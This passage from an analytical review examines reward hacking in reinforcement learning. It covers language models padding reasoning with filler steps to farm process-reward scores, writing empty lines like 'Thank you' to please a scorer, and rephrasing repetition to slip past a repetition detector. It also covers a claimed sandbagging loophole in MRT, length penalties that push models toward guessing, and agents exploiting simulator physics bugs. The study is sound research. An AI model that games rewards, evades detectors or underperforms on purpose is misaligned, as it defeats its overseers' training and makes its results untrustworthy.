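reward for a step = min(score − η, 0)

With η at 0.8, the five steps earn 0, 0, −0.1, 0 and 0. Fillers that score 0.95 now earn nothing, and fillers that score 0.2 lose 0.6 each. Since no step can earn more than zero, the return can never exceed the reward for the final answer. However, any step that scores below η now lowers the return, which gives the model an incentive to write fewer steps.

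*Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the check of the final answer already covers it. In the example, the rewards are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, 0.9, and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. Inserting the fillers leaves the total at 0.9, because each filler's score is added once and subtracted once. The return is therefore at most 1 plus the reward for a correct answer, however long the response is.

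Delta and potential-based shaping both use differences that cancel when summed, but they subtract in opposite orders. Shaping rewards a step with the new potential minus the old one, while Delta uses the present step's score minus the next step's. The order matters because training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Under shaping, with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, that sum is the negative of the potential *before* the step. The model cannot change it by choosing a different step, so shaping does not affect which steps the model learns to prefer. Under Delta, the sum is the score *of* the step, so Delta pushes the model toward steps that the scorer rates highly, and the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell does not cover it.

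In theory, Delta also leaves a slight incentive to delay the final step. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and can either write the final step or insert another filler step first. The final step earns no step reward, while the filler is credited with its own score, say 0.2. The reward for the final answer follows in both cases. The total over the whole response is the same, but the credit at that point is slightly higher for the filler. If Clip is applied first, no score is above zero, so the filler has no advantage. This may be one reason to use the two together, as Gao and colleagues did in their main experiments, though the run with Delta alone also stayed stable.

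The more familiar remedies, penalizing each step or dividing the scores by the number of steps, did worse. Some repetitive solutions still scored higher than the correct original. A fixed penalty works only if it is larger than the reward for an empty step, which can be nearly the maximum.

### The minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that the problem comes from summing the step rewards. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step, so adding filler steps cannot raise the value. In the invented example, the value is 0.7. Adding ten filler steps scored at 0.95 leaves it at 0.7, and adding ten scored at 0.2 lowers it to 0.2.

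The method multiplies each step's score by a weight that is large for low scores and close to zero for the rest, so the worst step's score makes up nearly the whole reward. That step and the steps before it share the credit or blame, and the steps after it get almost none.

Three open models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with a scorer trained on hand-labelled solution steps. When the step scores were summed, as is usual, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum step score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and the average reached 49.3%.

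When the step scores were added together, the model learned to plan without calculating, because the scorer gave high marks to steps that planned or analysed and lower marks to calculations that went wrong. One printed response to a trigonometry problem has seven titled steps, each describing something to do next. The last proposes adding up the results but gives no number. This fits the definition of a reward loop, because the model can write one plan after another and collect a high score for each without getting closer to the answer.

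Taking the minimum did not end the gaming. Cheng and colleagues found two further failures, and in both of them the responses had at most one step:

- **One enormous step.** They split a response into steps wherever it contained a blank line. One way of computing the baseline penalised responses with more steps, and under it the model stopped writing blank lines, so that its whole solution counted as one step. A different baseline fixed this.
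- **No solution at all.** When the scorer was the only source of reward, the model eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer reads from left to right and judged such a line without knowing that nothing would follow. The main run reached this point at around step 270, and every run without checked answers showed the same kind of gaming.

The minimum probably contributes to the second failure. Another step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest response is a single harmless line. This fix for the loop therefore creates some pressure to stop early. Checked answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to keep training stable, and the resulting model was the best in the study, averaging 53.3%.

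### Splitting one step into many

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scorer only to find the first wrong step in a solution that ends in a wrong answer. The trainer then gives a single reward of 0.5 at the end of the correct steps before that mistake, so a model cannot earn it again by adding steps. A correct solution earns the usual reward of 1.

The prompt asks the model to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the program uses those labels to divide the solution. During training, the models also began to exploit this by breaking large steps into many small ones.

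Suppose a wrong solution has three steps of 100 tokens each, and the mistake is in the last few tokens of the second step. Only the 100 tokens before the faulty step are rewarded. If the model divides the second step into ten steps of 10 tokens, nine of them pass, and 190 tokens are rewarded. The reward is still 0.5, but training now reinforces almost twice as much text, along with the habit of starting new steps.

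This is reward gaming but not strictly a reward loop, because the model can't earn more reward by repeating a cycle. It was also fairly harmless. Liu and colleagues report that the flawed model still did somewhat better than one trained with GRPO on final answers alone, although its reasoning had become long and fragmented, which they did not want.

Their remedy is to leave the end of the correct text unrewarded, cutting as many tokens as the question contains. The number of steps fell substantially, and average accuracy on eight benchmarks reached 35.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 33.7% with GRPO. They say the small steps now fall mostly in the unrewarded part, but the arithmetic supports this explanation only in some cases. In the example above, a 50-token cut leaves 50 rewarded tokens without splitting and 140 with it, so splitting still gains 90 tokens. The remedy worked in their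 experiments, but it is not clear why, and they call for a more principled one.

### Shaping theory returns

Two later methods build on the 1999 rule. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) defines the potential as the logarithm of the probability that the reasoning is still correct. If h is the estimated chance that a step goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right, then with γ = 1 the reward for the step is log(1 − h). A step with a 10% chance of going wrong earns about −0.105, and an empty step that carries no risk earns zero. No step can earn more than zero, so padding the reasoning with extra steps adds no reward.

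Zhang and colleagues report that training with this reward was about as good as training on checked answers and less prone to gaming than earlier process reward models. The shaping theorem cannot fully explain these results. It guarantees that adding shaping to another reward leaves the best behaviour under that reward unchanged, but these step rewards are meant to work without checked answers. They add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance of success, so a model that could inflate that estimate would still be rewarded for doing so.

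*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measures the potential instead of learning it. The method divides a solution into segments and, at each boundary, has the model answer immediately, several times. The potential is the share of these answers that are correct. An empty segment leaves this share roughly unchanged, so it shows no progress.

The method then penalizes length by lowering the discount γ from 1 for very short segments to 0.9 for long ones. A long segment that starts at a potential of 0.5 and makes no progress earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05. Dropping from 0.5 to 0.2 and climbing back would earn zero with γ = 1. With γ = 0.95 for both segments, it earns −0.31 and then +0.275, a net loss of 0.035. The program also chooses the segment boundaries itself, at points where the model is uncertain about the next token, and keeps to a set number of segments, so the model cannot create more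 rewards by labelling more steps.

Across three small models and five mathematics benchmarks, SHAPE's accuracy averaged about 3 percentage points higher than GRPO's, with roughly 30% fewer tokens. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 77.5%, and the average response shrank from 9,650 tokens to 7,404. When the researchers let γ fall as low as 0.7, responses became shorter still but performance collapsed. They attribute the collapse to models cutting their reasoning short to avoid the penalty.

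Ai and colleagues also claim to have found a loop in an earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT). In MRT, each segment of a successful solution earns a bonus equal to the final reward minus the potential at that point, so the bonus is larger when success looks less likely. They argue that a model could "sandbag" by deliberately lowering its chances to collect a larger bonus for recovering, much as the bicycle rode away from the goal in order to approach it again.

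The evidence for it is weak. It is a curve showing how often the potential dropped from one segment to the next, which is unsteady under MRT, with spikes late in training, and declines steadily under SHAPE. A drop shows that the reasoning got worse, but not that the model gained by it. In the formula as they write it, the bonus goes to the segment that recovers and the segment that caused the drop gets none, so it is hard to see how training would teach the model to cause drops. They also write that the potentials in between cancel when summed, which is not true of the formula they give and would close the loophole if it were. The output lengths are also evidence against it. A model that wandered to collect bonuses should write more, but the MRT models wrote less than the GRPO models in all three comparisons, for instance 4,632 tokens against 6,111.

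### Repetition that earns nothing

Language models repeat themselves for many reasons, and most repetition in training logs is not a reward loop. In the same experiments, the models that Ai and colleagues trained with GRPO produced unusually many responses close to the 32,000-token limit on the harder problems. Ai and colleagues interpret these responses as repetitive or incoherent text from a model that could not find a solution. GRPO rewarded only the final answer in these experiments, so a response that reached the limit without one earned no reward, however much it repeated.

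A case in *Stop Summation* is harder to classify. In a run with doubled step rewards and some checked answers, long, highly repetitive responses that ended in the right answer appeared at step 361. The checker gave them full marks, and training collapsed within five updates. The reward reinforced these responses, but for their answers rather than their repetition. The checker would have scored the same answer just as highly without the repetition, and extra steps could not add reward because the run used the minimum step reward instead of the sum.

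When Cheng and colleagues withheld the reward from responses that a repetition detector flagged, the model switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which got past the detector. This still does not show that repetition earned more reward than a plain correct answer.

RAGEN, a 2025 study that trained language-model agents on simple multi-turn games, reports another relevant case, the "Echo Trap." During training, the agents' reasoning settled into stock phrases, their rollouts became more alike, and performance fell. The phrases had appeared in rollouts that earned reward. Basic GRPO credits every token of a winning rollout equally, so it reinforces a useless phrase along with the winning move. But repeating the phrase within a rollout earns no extra reward, so the agent isn't in a loop that earns reward on each repetition. Once all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the reward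 does nothing to break the habit.

The padding test that Gao and colleagues ran on finished solutions would distinguish most of these cases with little effort. If adding a repetition raises the return, there is a loop to exploit, but if the return stays the same, the repetition has another cause.

### How strong a recurrence is this?

The padded solutions count as a true recurrence of the reward loop in research training. Each empty step earned reward, padding increased during training while accuracy fell, and changing the step reward restored accuracy. The researchers created the loophole by accident when they built the reward in the most obvious way to test whether step scores would help a model reason. This makes the result better evidence than *Boat Race*, where the loop was planted. *Stop Summation* reports a second case, from a different team using newer models and a scorer trained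 on human labels.

No developer appears to have reported a loop of this kind while training a model meant for release. The nearest production case, OpenAI's "calculator hacking", concerns reward for using a tool. Developers seem to have come close, though. Gao and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a released model, was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. When they normalised step scores as that work did, the method held up for two passes through the data, but accuracy had fallen to 12.36% by the fifth. They do not say whether padding caused the fall. Cheng and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's later report on its reasoning model R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

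Developers also have little to gain from taking the risk. Once Clip and Delta had made the step scores safe, they improved the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by less than one point over rewarding the final answer alone, and that of the strongest 7-billion-parameter model by about 0.2 points. PURE's gains were larger. It matched the accuracy of training on checked answers in about 30% of the training steps, and its best model finished 5 points ahead on average. But 4.5 of those 5 points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where the model solved nine more problems out of forty. On the other two models, the lead was 3.8 and 2.7 points.

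When researchers added up a reward for every step, a small model found a reward loop within one pass through the data. The rarity of such loops in reports on language models is therefore weak evidence that the models would avoid them.

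## Do reward offsets and step costs still distort behaviour?

The step scores that led to padded solutions depended on what each step contained. A reward offset is cruder, because every step gets the same amount whatever the agent does. If an episode lasts T steps, ends with a terminal reward R and adds a constant c at each step, then without discounting

return = R + cT

As in the room with the open door, a negative c favours short episodes and a positive c favours long ones.

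### When quitting beats trying

Suppose that success pays 50 after 10 steps, that a failed attempt runs to a limit of 50 steps, and that the agent can quit after 5. Each step costs 1. Success then returns 40, failure −50 and quitting −5. If the agent succeeds with probability p, trying returns on average

40p − 50(1 − p) = 90p − 50

Trying earns more on average than the −5 from quitting only if the probability of success, p, is above one half. An agent that would succeed four times in ten averages −14 by trying, so it should quit.

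Lowering the cost to 0.1 per step moves the threshold from one half to one twelfth. But an untrained agent may succeed less often than that, and once it always quits, it stops getting the practice that would raise p.

A reward offset can arise without anyone choosing it. In the imitation-learning systems described earlier, the sign of the learned reward determined whether agents prolonged their episodes or ended them early. Kostrikov and colleagues add that such a bias might work well in some environments. For example, if a simulated walker's episode ends when it falls, a reward that is always positive encourages it to stay upright, which is most of the task. Tests on walkers alone would therefore fail to reveal the flaw.

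### What GRPO cancels

Under GRPO, a per-episode offset leaves advantages unchanged because adding the same constant to every reward in a group raises the group's mean by that constant. A per-step constant changes the advantages because rollouts differ in length and longer ones accumulate more of it.

If one of four rollouts in the example above quits and the other three fail, their returns are −5, −50, −50 and −50, with a mean of −38.75 and a standard deviation of about 19.5. The rollout that quits has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each, so training reinforces the quick exit, as it did in *Island Navigation*. Adding 100 to all four returns doesn't change these advantages.

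If one of the three attempts succeeds, the returns are −5, −50, −50 and 40, and the quitter's advantage is still +0.30. If two succeed, its advantage is negative. The quitter's return is above the group's mean when fewer than half of the other rollouts succeed, which is the same threshold as before.

A smaller step cost helps only when the group contains a success. With a cost of 0.01, the group without a success has returns of −0.05, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as before. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) note in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO's advantage doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. In the group with one success, the smaller cost lowers the quitter's advantage from +0.30 to about −0.56.

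### Charging for every token

Most training on checked answers has no step reward, so c is zero. Developers reintroduce step costs when they try to shorten a model's reasoning, which is often far longer than necessary and costs money to generate.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, use the plainest version. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about sound clips. Its reward combined the correctness of the answer, the format, a judge's score for the reasoning, and a length term:

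δ × (1 − length ÷ L)

Here δ is a weight and L is a reference length. Every rollout gets this term, whether its answer is right or wrong. GRPO cancels the constant δ, leaving a penalty of δ ÷ L per token.

With a reward like this, a model guesses instead of quitting, because a guess is sometimes right. In an invented example, a right answer earns 1 and a full reasoning trace incurs a penalty of 0.4. The model is right 70% of the time when it reasons and 40% of the time when it guesses at once. Reasoning earns 0.3 on average and guessing earns 0.4, so the model should guess.

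Yu and colleagues added the length term because the judge's criteria reward detail, which pushes the model to write more and more. They report that the two pressures balanced at a stable length without a "degenerate collapse". So a step cost can be harmless if another part of the reward encourages reasoning, though the balance depends on the weights.

A common alternative is to penalise length only in correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) defines such a reward as 1 minus a small factor times the length for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one. This removes the classical incentive to give up early to avoid step costs, because a wrong answer earns nothing however short it is. With a factor of 0.0001, every correct answer shorter than 10,000 tokens still scores higher than any wrong one.

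Guessing can still earn more reward than reasoning. If the model is right 80% of the time after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, it earns 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 on average. If it could guess right half the time in a few tokens, it would earn almost 0.5. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply mixing a length penalty with the correctness reward often makes models perform worse.

### A model that skipped its reasoning

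Ning, Kuo and Gomes (*Learning When to Stop*, 2025) tried to prevent this trade and only partly succeeded. Their model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, reasons by passing its internal state back to itself instead of writing words, and a small added classifier decides after each step whether to stop. They trained it with GRPO on school mathematics problems.

They penalised length only in correct answers and centred the penalty on zero within each group, so that a group's total reward could rise only if more answers were correct. They found that the penalty could still make the model shorten its reasoning and lose accuracy. GRPO's arithmetic may explain this. If every answer in a group is correct, centring subtracts the same constant from each rollout's reward, which GRPO would have cancelled anyway. Shorter answers still score higher than longer ones, and training reinforces them.

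Ning and colleagues then reversed the length penalty on harder questions, so that longer correct reasoning earned more if any rollout in the group failed. With this change, one model used 53% fewer reasoning tokens and its accuracy rose from 49.73% to 50.11%. Another used 62% fewer, but its accuracy fell from 51.40% to 48.14%.

Both trained models answered some test questions without reasoning. This was probably sensible in many cases, since wrong answers were generally more common after long reasoning than after short. The models also did not guess on every question. A comparison model trained to answer without reasoning was right only 26.46% of the time. The evidence suggests that the trained models reasoned slightly too little, which is a much milder problem than abandoning the task.

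### When a correct answer scores below average

*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports larger losses. Vollmer built the two Metis-1.6 language models alone, then tried several stages of reinforcement learning on the larger one. The released version includes none of those stages.

The first stage encouraged short answers. Three quarters of its prompts were formatting and tool-calling tasks, which need little reasoning, and none were science questions. By step 198, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had fallen from 52.02% to 43.43%, and the median response had shrunk from 13,857 tokens to 2,687. By the end of the stage, the score had fallen to 35.86%. Vollmer attributes the decline to the model learning to be brief on tasks that allow it and carrying that brevity over to science. That seems plausible, but Vollmer has not reported a rerun with a more balanced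 set of prompts.

The next stage trained a specialist on mathematics and science with a different length reward. A correct answer earned 1 if its length was at most the median for correct answers in its group, and 1 − λ if it was longer. A wrong answer earned 0.

Let p be the share of the group's answers that are correct, and q the share of those that count as short. The group's mean reward is

p × [q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)] = p × [1 − λ(1 − q)]

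A long correct answer gets a negative advantage when its reward, 1 − λ, is below this mean. That happens when

p > (1 − λ) ÷ [1 − λ(1 − q)]

Vollmer set λ to 0.5, and the median makes q about 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or two thirds. In a group of 16, the sign changes once 11 answers are correct.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Mean reward | Long correct answer minus mean |
|---|---|---|
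| 8 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| 10 | 0.469 | +0.031 |
| 12 | 0.563 | −0.063 |
| 16 | 0.750 | −0.250 |

Once a problem becomes easy, training makes the longer correct solutions less likely. The specialist's scores rose and then fell. The percentages for HMMT, a mathematics contest, correspond to 4, 12, 14 and 8 problems out of 33.

| Training step | GPQA Diamond (%) | Median tokens on GPQA Diamond | HMMT February 2026 (%) |
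|---|---|---|---|
| Start of this stage | 35.86 | 978 | 12.12 |
| 40 | 43.94 | 1,122 | 36.36 |
| 50 | 41.41 | 1,002 | 42.42 |
| 78 | 34.34 | 676 | 24.24 |

Vollmer attributes the decline to the change of sign. The derivation is correct, but this explanation is doubtful because subtracting the group's mean does not, on average, change the direction in which training moves the model. A short correct answer earns 0.5 more than a long correct one on easy and hard problems alike, so the pressure towards brevity doesn't begin at two thirds. The moving median may matter more, because about half of the correct answers count as long however short they become, and so the pressure continues.

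For comparison, *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Song and Zheng, 2025) rewards brevity only when every rollout in a group is correct, so p is 1 and every correct answer of above-average length gets a negative advantage. Yet the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.3% to 56.1% during this stage of training. Negative advantages for long correct answers are therefore not enough to cause a collapse, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

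Vollmer's fix replaces any negative advantage of a correct answer with zero. This would slow the shortening but not stop it, because short correct answers would still get a positive advantage. Vollmer did not rerun the reasoning specialist with the fix. The specialists that used it trained for at most 20 steps, and the original reasoning specialist was still doing well at step 40, so these runs can't show whether the fix works.

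### Do wrong answers make a model write more?

Length penalties push models to write less, but many researchers have seen responses grow during training even without a reward for length. Fatemi and colleagues offer an explanation based on PPO.

PPO's second network, the value network, learns to predict the final reward from the text so far. The prediction error at each token is the change in the prediction, except at the last token, where it is the final reward minus the last prediction. A token's advantage is its own error, plus λ times the next token's error, plus λ² times the one after that, and so on. Developers often set this λ, which is unrelated to Vollmer's, to 0.95.

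The theorem concerns a response of T tokens with a single reward r at the end. It assumes that the prediction changes by at most ε from one token to the next, and that the final error R has the same sign as r. The average loss per token is then proportional to

- −R ÷ [T(1 − λ)], with an error of order ε ÷ (1 − λ), if λ is below 1
- −R, with an error of order εT ÷ 2, if λ equals 1

With λ at 0.95, the credit for the final error fades as it passes back through the text, and in a long response it totals about 20R regardless of length. Averaging over T tokens gives 20R ÷ T, so if R is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive.

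This conclusion doesn't follow from the size of the loss. PPO changes the probabilities of the tokens in a response that the model has already written, so the response's length is fixed. It doesn't compare finished responses and move towards the one with the lowest loss. A lower loss on a long wrong answer means that training pushes the model away from that answer more weakly, not that it pushes the model towards it.

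The error term is also a problem. For a 10,000-token response with R at −0.5, the theorem guarantees the sign of the loss only if the prediction never changes by more than about 0.00005 between tokens. Fatemi and colleagues say the sign holds "with high probability", but don't prove it.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5, and found that the loss fell as responses grew. But the loss is divided by the response length T, so it would have fallen whatever made the responses grow. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the negative reward made them longer.

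A different argument for the same conclusion is safer. After a wrong answer, the final token, which ends the response, gets the full negative advantage, so training makes the model less likely to stop there. A token 100 places earlier gets only about 0.6% of that advantage, because 0.95 to the power of 100 is about 0.006, so training does much less to discourage continuing. The effect resembles discounting, under which an agent that can't avoid a penalty does best to postpone it.

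But this pressure disappears once the value network correctly predicts −0.5 for a hopeless problem, because the final error is then zero. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the network's predictions tend to lag behind the true value, which would keep the pressure going for a while. The pressure doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward.

Their results with solvable problems fit this account. Further PPO training on just eight problems cut the average response length of two models by 54% and 40%, without a length penalty. They report that average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4% for the smaller model and from 71.6% to 72.1% for the larger. However, both models got slightly worse on all three mathematics benchmarks, and a large gain on a multiple-choice science test offset these losses.

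### Dividing by length

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) finds another cause in GRPO itself. The usual GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.002 in a 500-token answer and −0.0002 in a 5,000-token answer. GRPO therefore penalizes each token less in longer wrong answers and reinforces each token more in shorter correct ones.

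The paper suggests that this bias may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. It also finds the bias in several open-source PPO implementations. Its corrected method, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length and by the standard deviation.

Fatemi and colleagues object that dividing by length need not shrink the total, because a longer response also has more tokens to add up. That holds for the total, but not for a choice that both responses share, such as the first token. Their own proof that GRPO favours shorter correct answers concerns the first token and relies on the same division by length.

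*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) provides the best evidence that training on failures lengthens responses. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation made responses grow faster and stay longer. Training only on negative advantages reproduced this growth, while training only on positive ones did not. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) likewise found that training on both correct and incorrect responses gave longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

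Neither result shows how much of the growth comes from dividing by length, because punishing the decision to stop could cause it too. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tried the corrected method, but reports only that performance followed the same trends as before.

Researchers also point out that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found for a small model trained with GRPO. This is weak evidence that the reward distorts behaviour, since hard problems tend to produce both long answers and mistakes. Fatemi and colleagues found the same gap in Phi-4, which isn't a reasoning model. On one mathematics benchmark, its wrong answers averaged 1,107 tokens and its correct ones 529.

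### A collapse without a clear cause

Fatemi and colleagues also report a result that could be the closest thing to a classical early exit in ordinary reasoning training. They used GRPO to train a model on four problems that it couldn't solve. Every rollout earned the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and only the KL penalty affected training. The model soon wrote fewer than 80 tokens per response. They suggest that shorter responses probably incur a smaller KL penalty. If so, the penalty acted as a step cost, and the model learned to end its responses early because that reduced the penalty.

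There are reasons to doubt this. The model's wrong answers on two mathematics benchmarks averaged more than 10,000 tokens before training, so stopping after 80 tokens departs far from the reference model and should itself incur a KL penalty. The plot's caption also mentions a collapse only in the *minimum* response length, a weaker claim than the one in the text. Repeating the run without the KL penalty would show whether the penalty was responsible.

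### Which of these are offsets?

A strict step cost applies to failed attempts as well as successful ones, so a quick failure is better than a slow one. Few of the cases meet this definition.

| Case | Does a wrong answer earn more if it is short? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Length term for every answer (Yu and colleagues) | Yes | A true step cost, but no reported collapse |
| Length reward for correct answers only (Ning and colleagues, Vollmer's specialist, Song and Zheng) | No | Related: the reward trades accuracy for brevity |
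| PPO with λ below 1 | No | Related: a temporary effect of wrong predictions |
| GRPO's division by length | No | Related: unequal weights, with the reward unchanged |
| Collapse on unsolvable problems (Fatemi and colleagues) | Only if the KL penalty acts as a step cost | Undecided |

The clearest offset failure in a language model is still the one in *Island Navigation*, where small models learned to walk into the water. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a penalty on each step could make a reasoning model end its response early instead of solving the problem, but they did not test this.

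Related failures do occur in language models, but they are easy to overlook. An agent in a grid world quits by doing something visible, such as leaving the room. When a language model answers a single question, a cost on each token can only change what it writes and when it stops. If it stops too soon, it still gives an answer, which may be a guess but looks much like any other answer.

Developers also want shorter responses, so a falling length curve looks like success. Researchers know the problem, but they usually call it "length collapse" and treat it as an efficiency issue. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) reports it in existing methods for shortening reasoning. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the Light-R1 project limits its reward for short correct answers to prevent length collapse early in training.

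Developers will see the damage only if they measure accuracy on tasks that need long reasoning. During Vollmer's first stage, the model's score for following instructions rose from 71.07% to 84.48% while its science score fell. A developer who tested only instruction following would have considered the training a success.

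## Have violations of simulated physics disappeared, or only the simulators?

Reward loops and step penalties can arise wherever something rewards or penalizes an agent during a task, including in plain text. A physical-constraint violation requires a program that calculates how bodies move and gets part of the calculation wrong. Ordinary training on mathematics and code contains no such program, which may fully explain why nobody reports the pattern there.

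### Energy from nowhere

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many of the best accounts, told first-hand by researchers who work on artificial evolution. One is about Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures built from connected blocks. When he selected them for swimming, some twitched small body parts very quickly. The simulator's errors on fast motion added energy, which let the creatures swim at unrealistic speeds. When he selected them for jumping, some knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After he patched these faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed physics.

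Sims also got tall, rigid creatures that earned a high speed by falling over. They don't belong here, because a real tower falls too.

Nick Cheney and colleagues found a subtler case when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. In one long step, the bottom cells of such a robot could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out again. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator set its time step.

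Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment had a cruder fault. He evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and rewarded lower mechanical stress with a better score. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that its value became too large to store and rolled over to zero, which the program scored as no stress.

The best-known case in reinforcement learning comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which two teams learned to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Seekers earned 1 point when they saw any hider and lost 1 when all the hiders were out of sight. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million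 episodes the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and "surf" it to the shelter.

Surfing works because an agent's movement action applies a force to its own body even when it isn't standing on the ground, so an agent that grips the box beneath it moves the box too. A person on a crate can't do this, because they have nothing outside the crate to push against. The physics engine may have solved its equations correctly, but the designers had given it equations that wrongly treated the agent's own effort as an external force.

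Nobody repaired the simulator during the game. The hiders learned to lock every box before building, although teams of one or two often seem to have run out of time. Baker and colleagues also mention agents that exploited inaccuracies in the physics itself, and OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says that agents quite often find inaccuracies to exploit. A summary by the technical publisher Packt describes hiders that used faulty contact physics to remove the ramps, and seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward.

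### Why simulators leave gaps

A simulator calculates motion in discrete time steps. The simplest rule, Euler's method, assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. Sims's swimming simulator used a simple version of this method.

Consider a weight on a frictionless spring. In reality its energy never changes. Under the plainest form of Euler's method, each time step multiplies the energy by

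1 + (hω)²

where h is the length of the step and ω is how fast the weight oscillates, in radians per second. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a slow weight (ω = 1) gains about 1% in energy over a second. A weight that oscillates ten times as fast ends the second with 2.7 times the energy it started with. Halving the step reduces that factor to about 1.65 but doesn't remove the gain. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the formula shows why a rapid twitch could earn so much more than a slow stroke.

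Contact causes a different error. A foot falling at 3 metres per second travels 3 centimetres in a time step of 0.01 seconds, so it can be almost 3 centimetres underground when the simulator first detects the collision. Many simulators then push it out as though the ground were a compressed spring. The foot lost no energy compressing that spring, so the push adds energy to the simulation. The added energy grows with the square of the depth, so a time step ten times as long can add a hundred times as much. This is why Cheney's robots benefited from being small.

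Tolerances leave a third kind of gap. Computers round most numbers, so a check that allowed no error would reject many correct designs. Suppose 26 discs lie in a row across a strip one metre long, and the check ignores overlaps of up to a millimetre. The diameters can then add up to 1.025 metres, because the discs can overlap by a millimetre at each of the 25 contacts.

An engineer who simulates a single sensible design may never notice these errors. A search tries thousands or millions of designs and keeps those with the highest scores, including any that score high because of an error. Fixing the simulator can also take several rounds. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch, a computer scientist, used an evolutionary algorithm to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms for a group of physicists. The first result put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists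 corrected their energy model, the next result broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### What the environment explanation predicts

Training a language model on mathematics or code does not involve simulating forces or collisions, so no behaviour can earn reward by exploiting errors in those calculations.

This explanation of the absence is hard to dispute, but it is nearly true by definition. It also means that we can learn nothing about language models from the absence, because a model inclined to exploit bad physics would behave the same in these environments as one that wasn't.

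If only the simulators have disappeared, violations should return wherever someone optimises a language model's output against a physical or geometric simulator that has errors worth exploiting. The corresponding prediction held for reward loops, which came back when Çağatan and Zhao trained models on a map that contained one.

Reinforcement learning against a simulator changes the model's weights, so the model can learn to repeat an exploit. In evolutionary search, the weights stay fixed while the model writes many programs, and the search keeps the ones that score best, so an exploit is preserved only in a program. A case from evolutionary search can show that programs written by a language model still exploit errors in an evaluator, but not that training would teach a model to exploit them.

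### Reinforcement learning: little evidence either way

The most direct test would use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Training one by reinforcement learning in a robot simulator recreates all the conditions of the classical cases. A search of recent preprints on such training found no report of a physics exploit, nor did a second search on language models and physics simulation.

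Two searches provide very little evidence for a conclusion. A team that fixes a fault in its simulator may mention it only in an appendix, or not at all. The searches also left out language models trained to design machine parts, molecules or circuits, where a simulation can supply the score, so the question is open for those fields.

Few people seem to have looked for such violations. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models of 2 to 32 billion parameters that handle both images and text, calls reward hacking in such models underexplored. Its experiments used safety questions about images and deliberately extreme rewards, with no simulated physics. People who train agents in simulators still expect violations of physics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the subject, lists simulator bugs among practical failures, with the symptom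 that a policy does something impossible.

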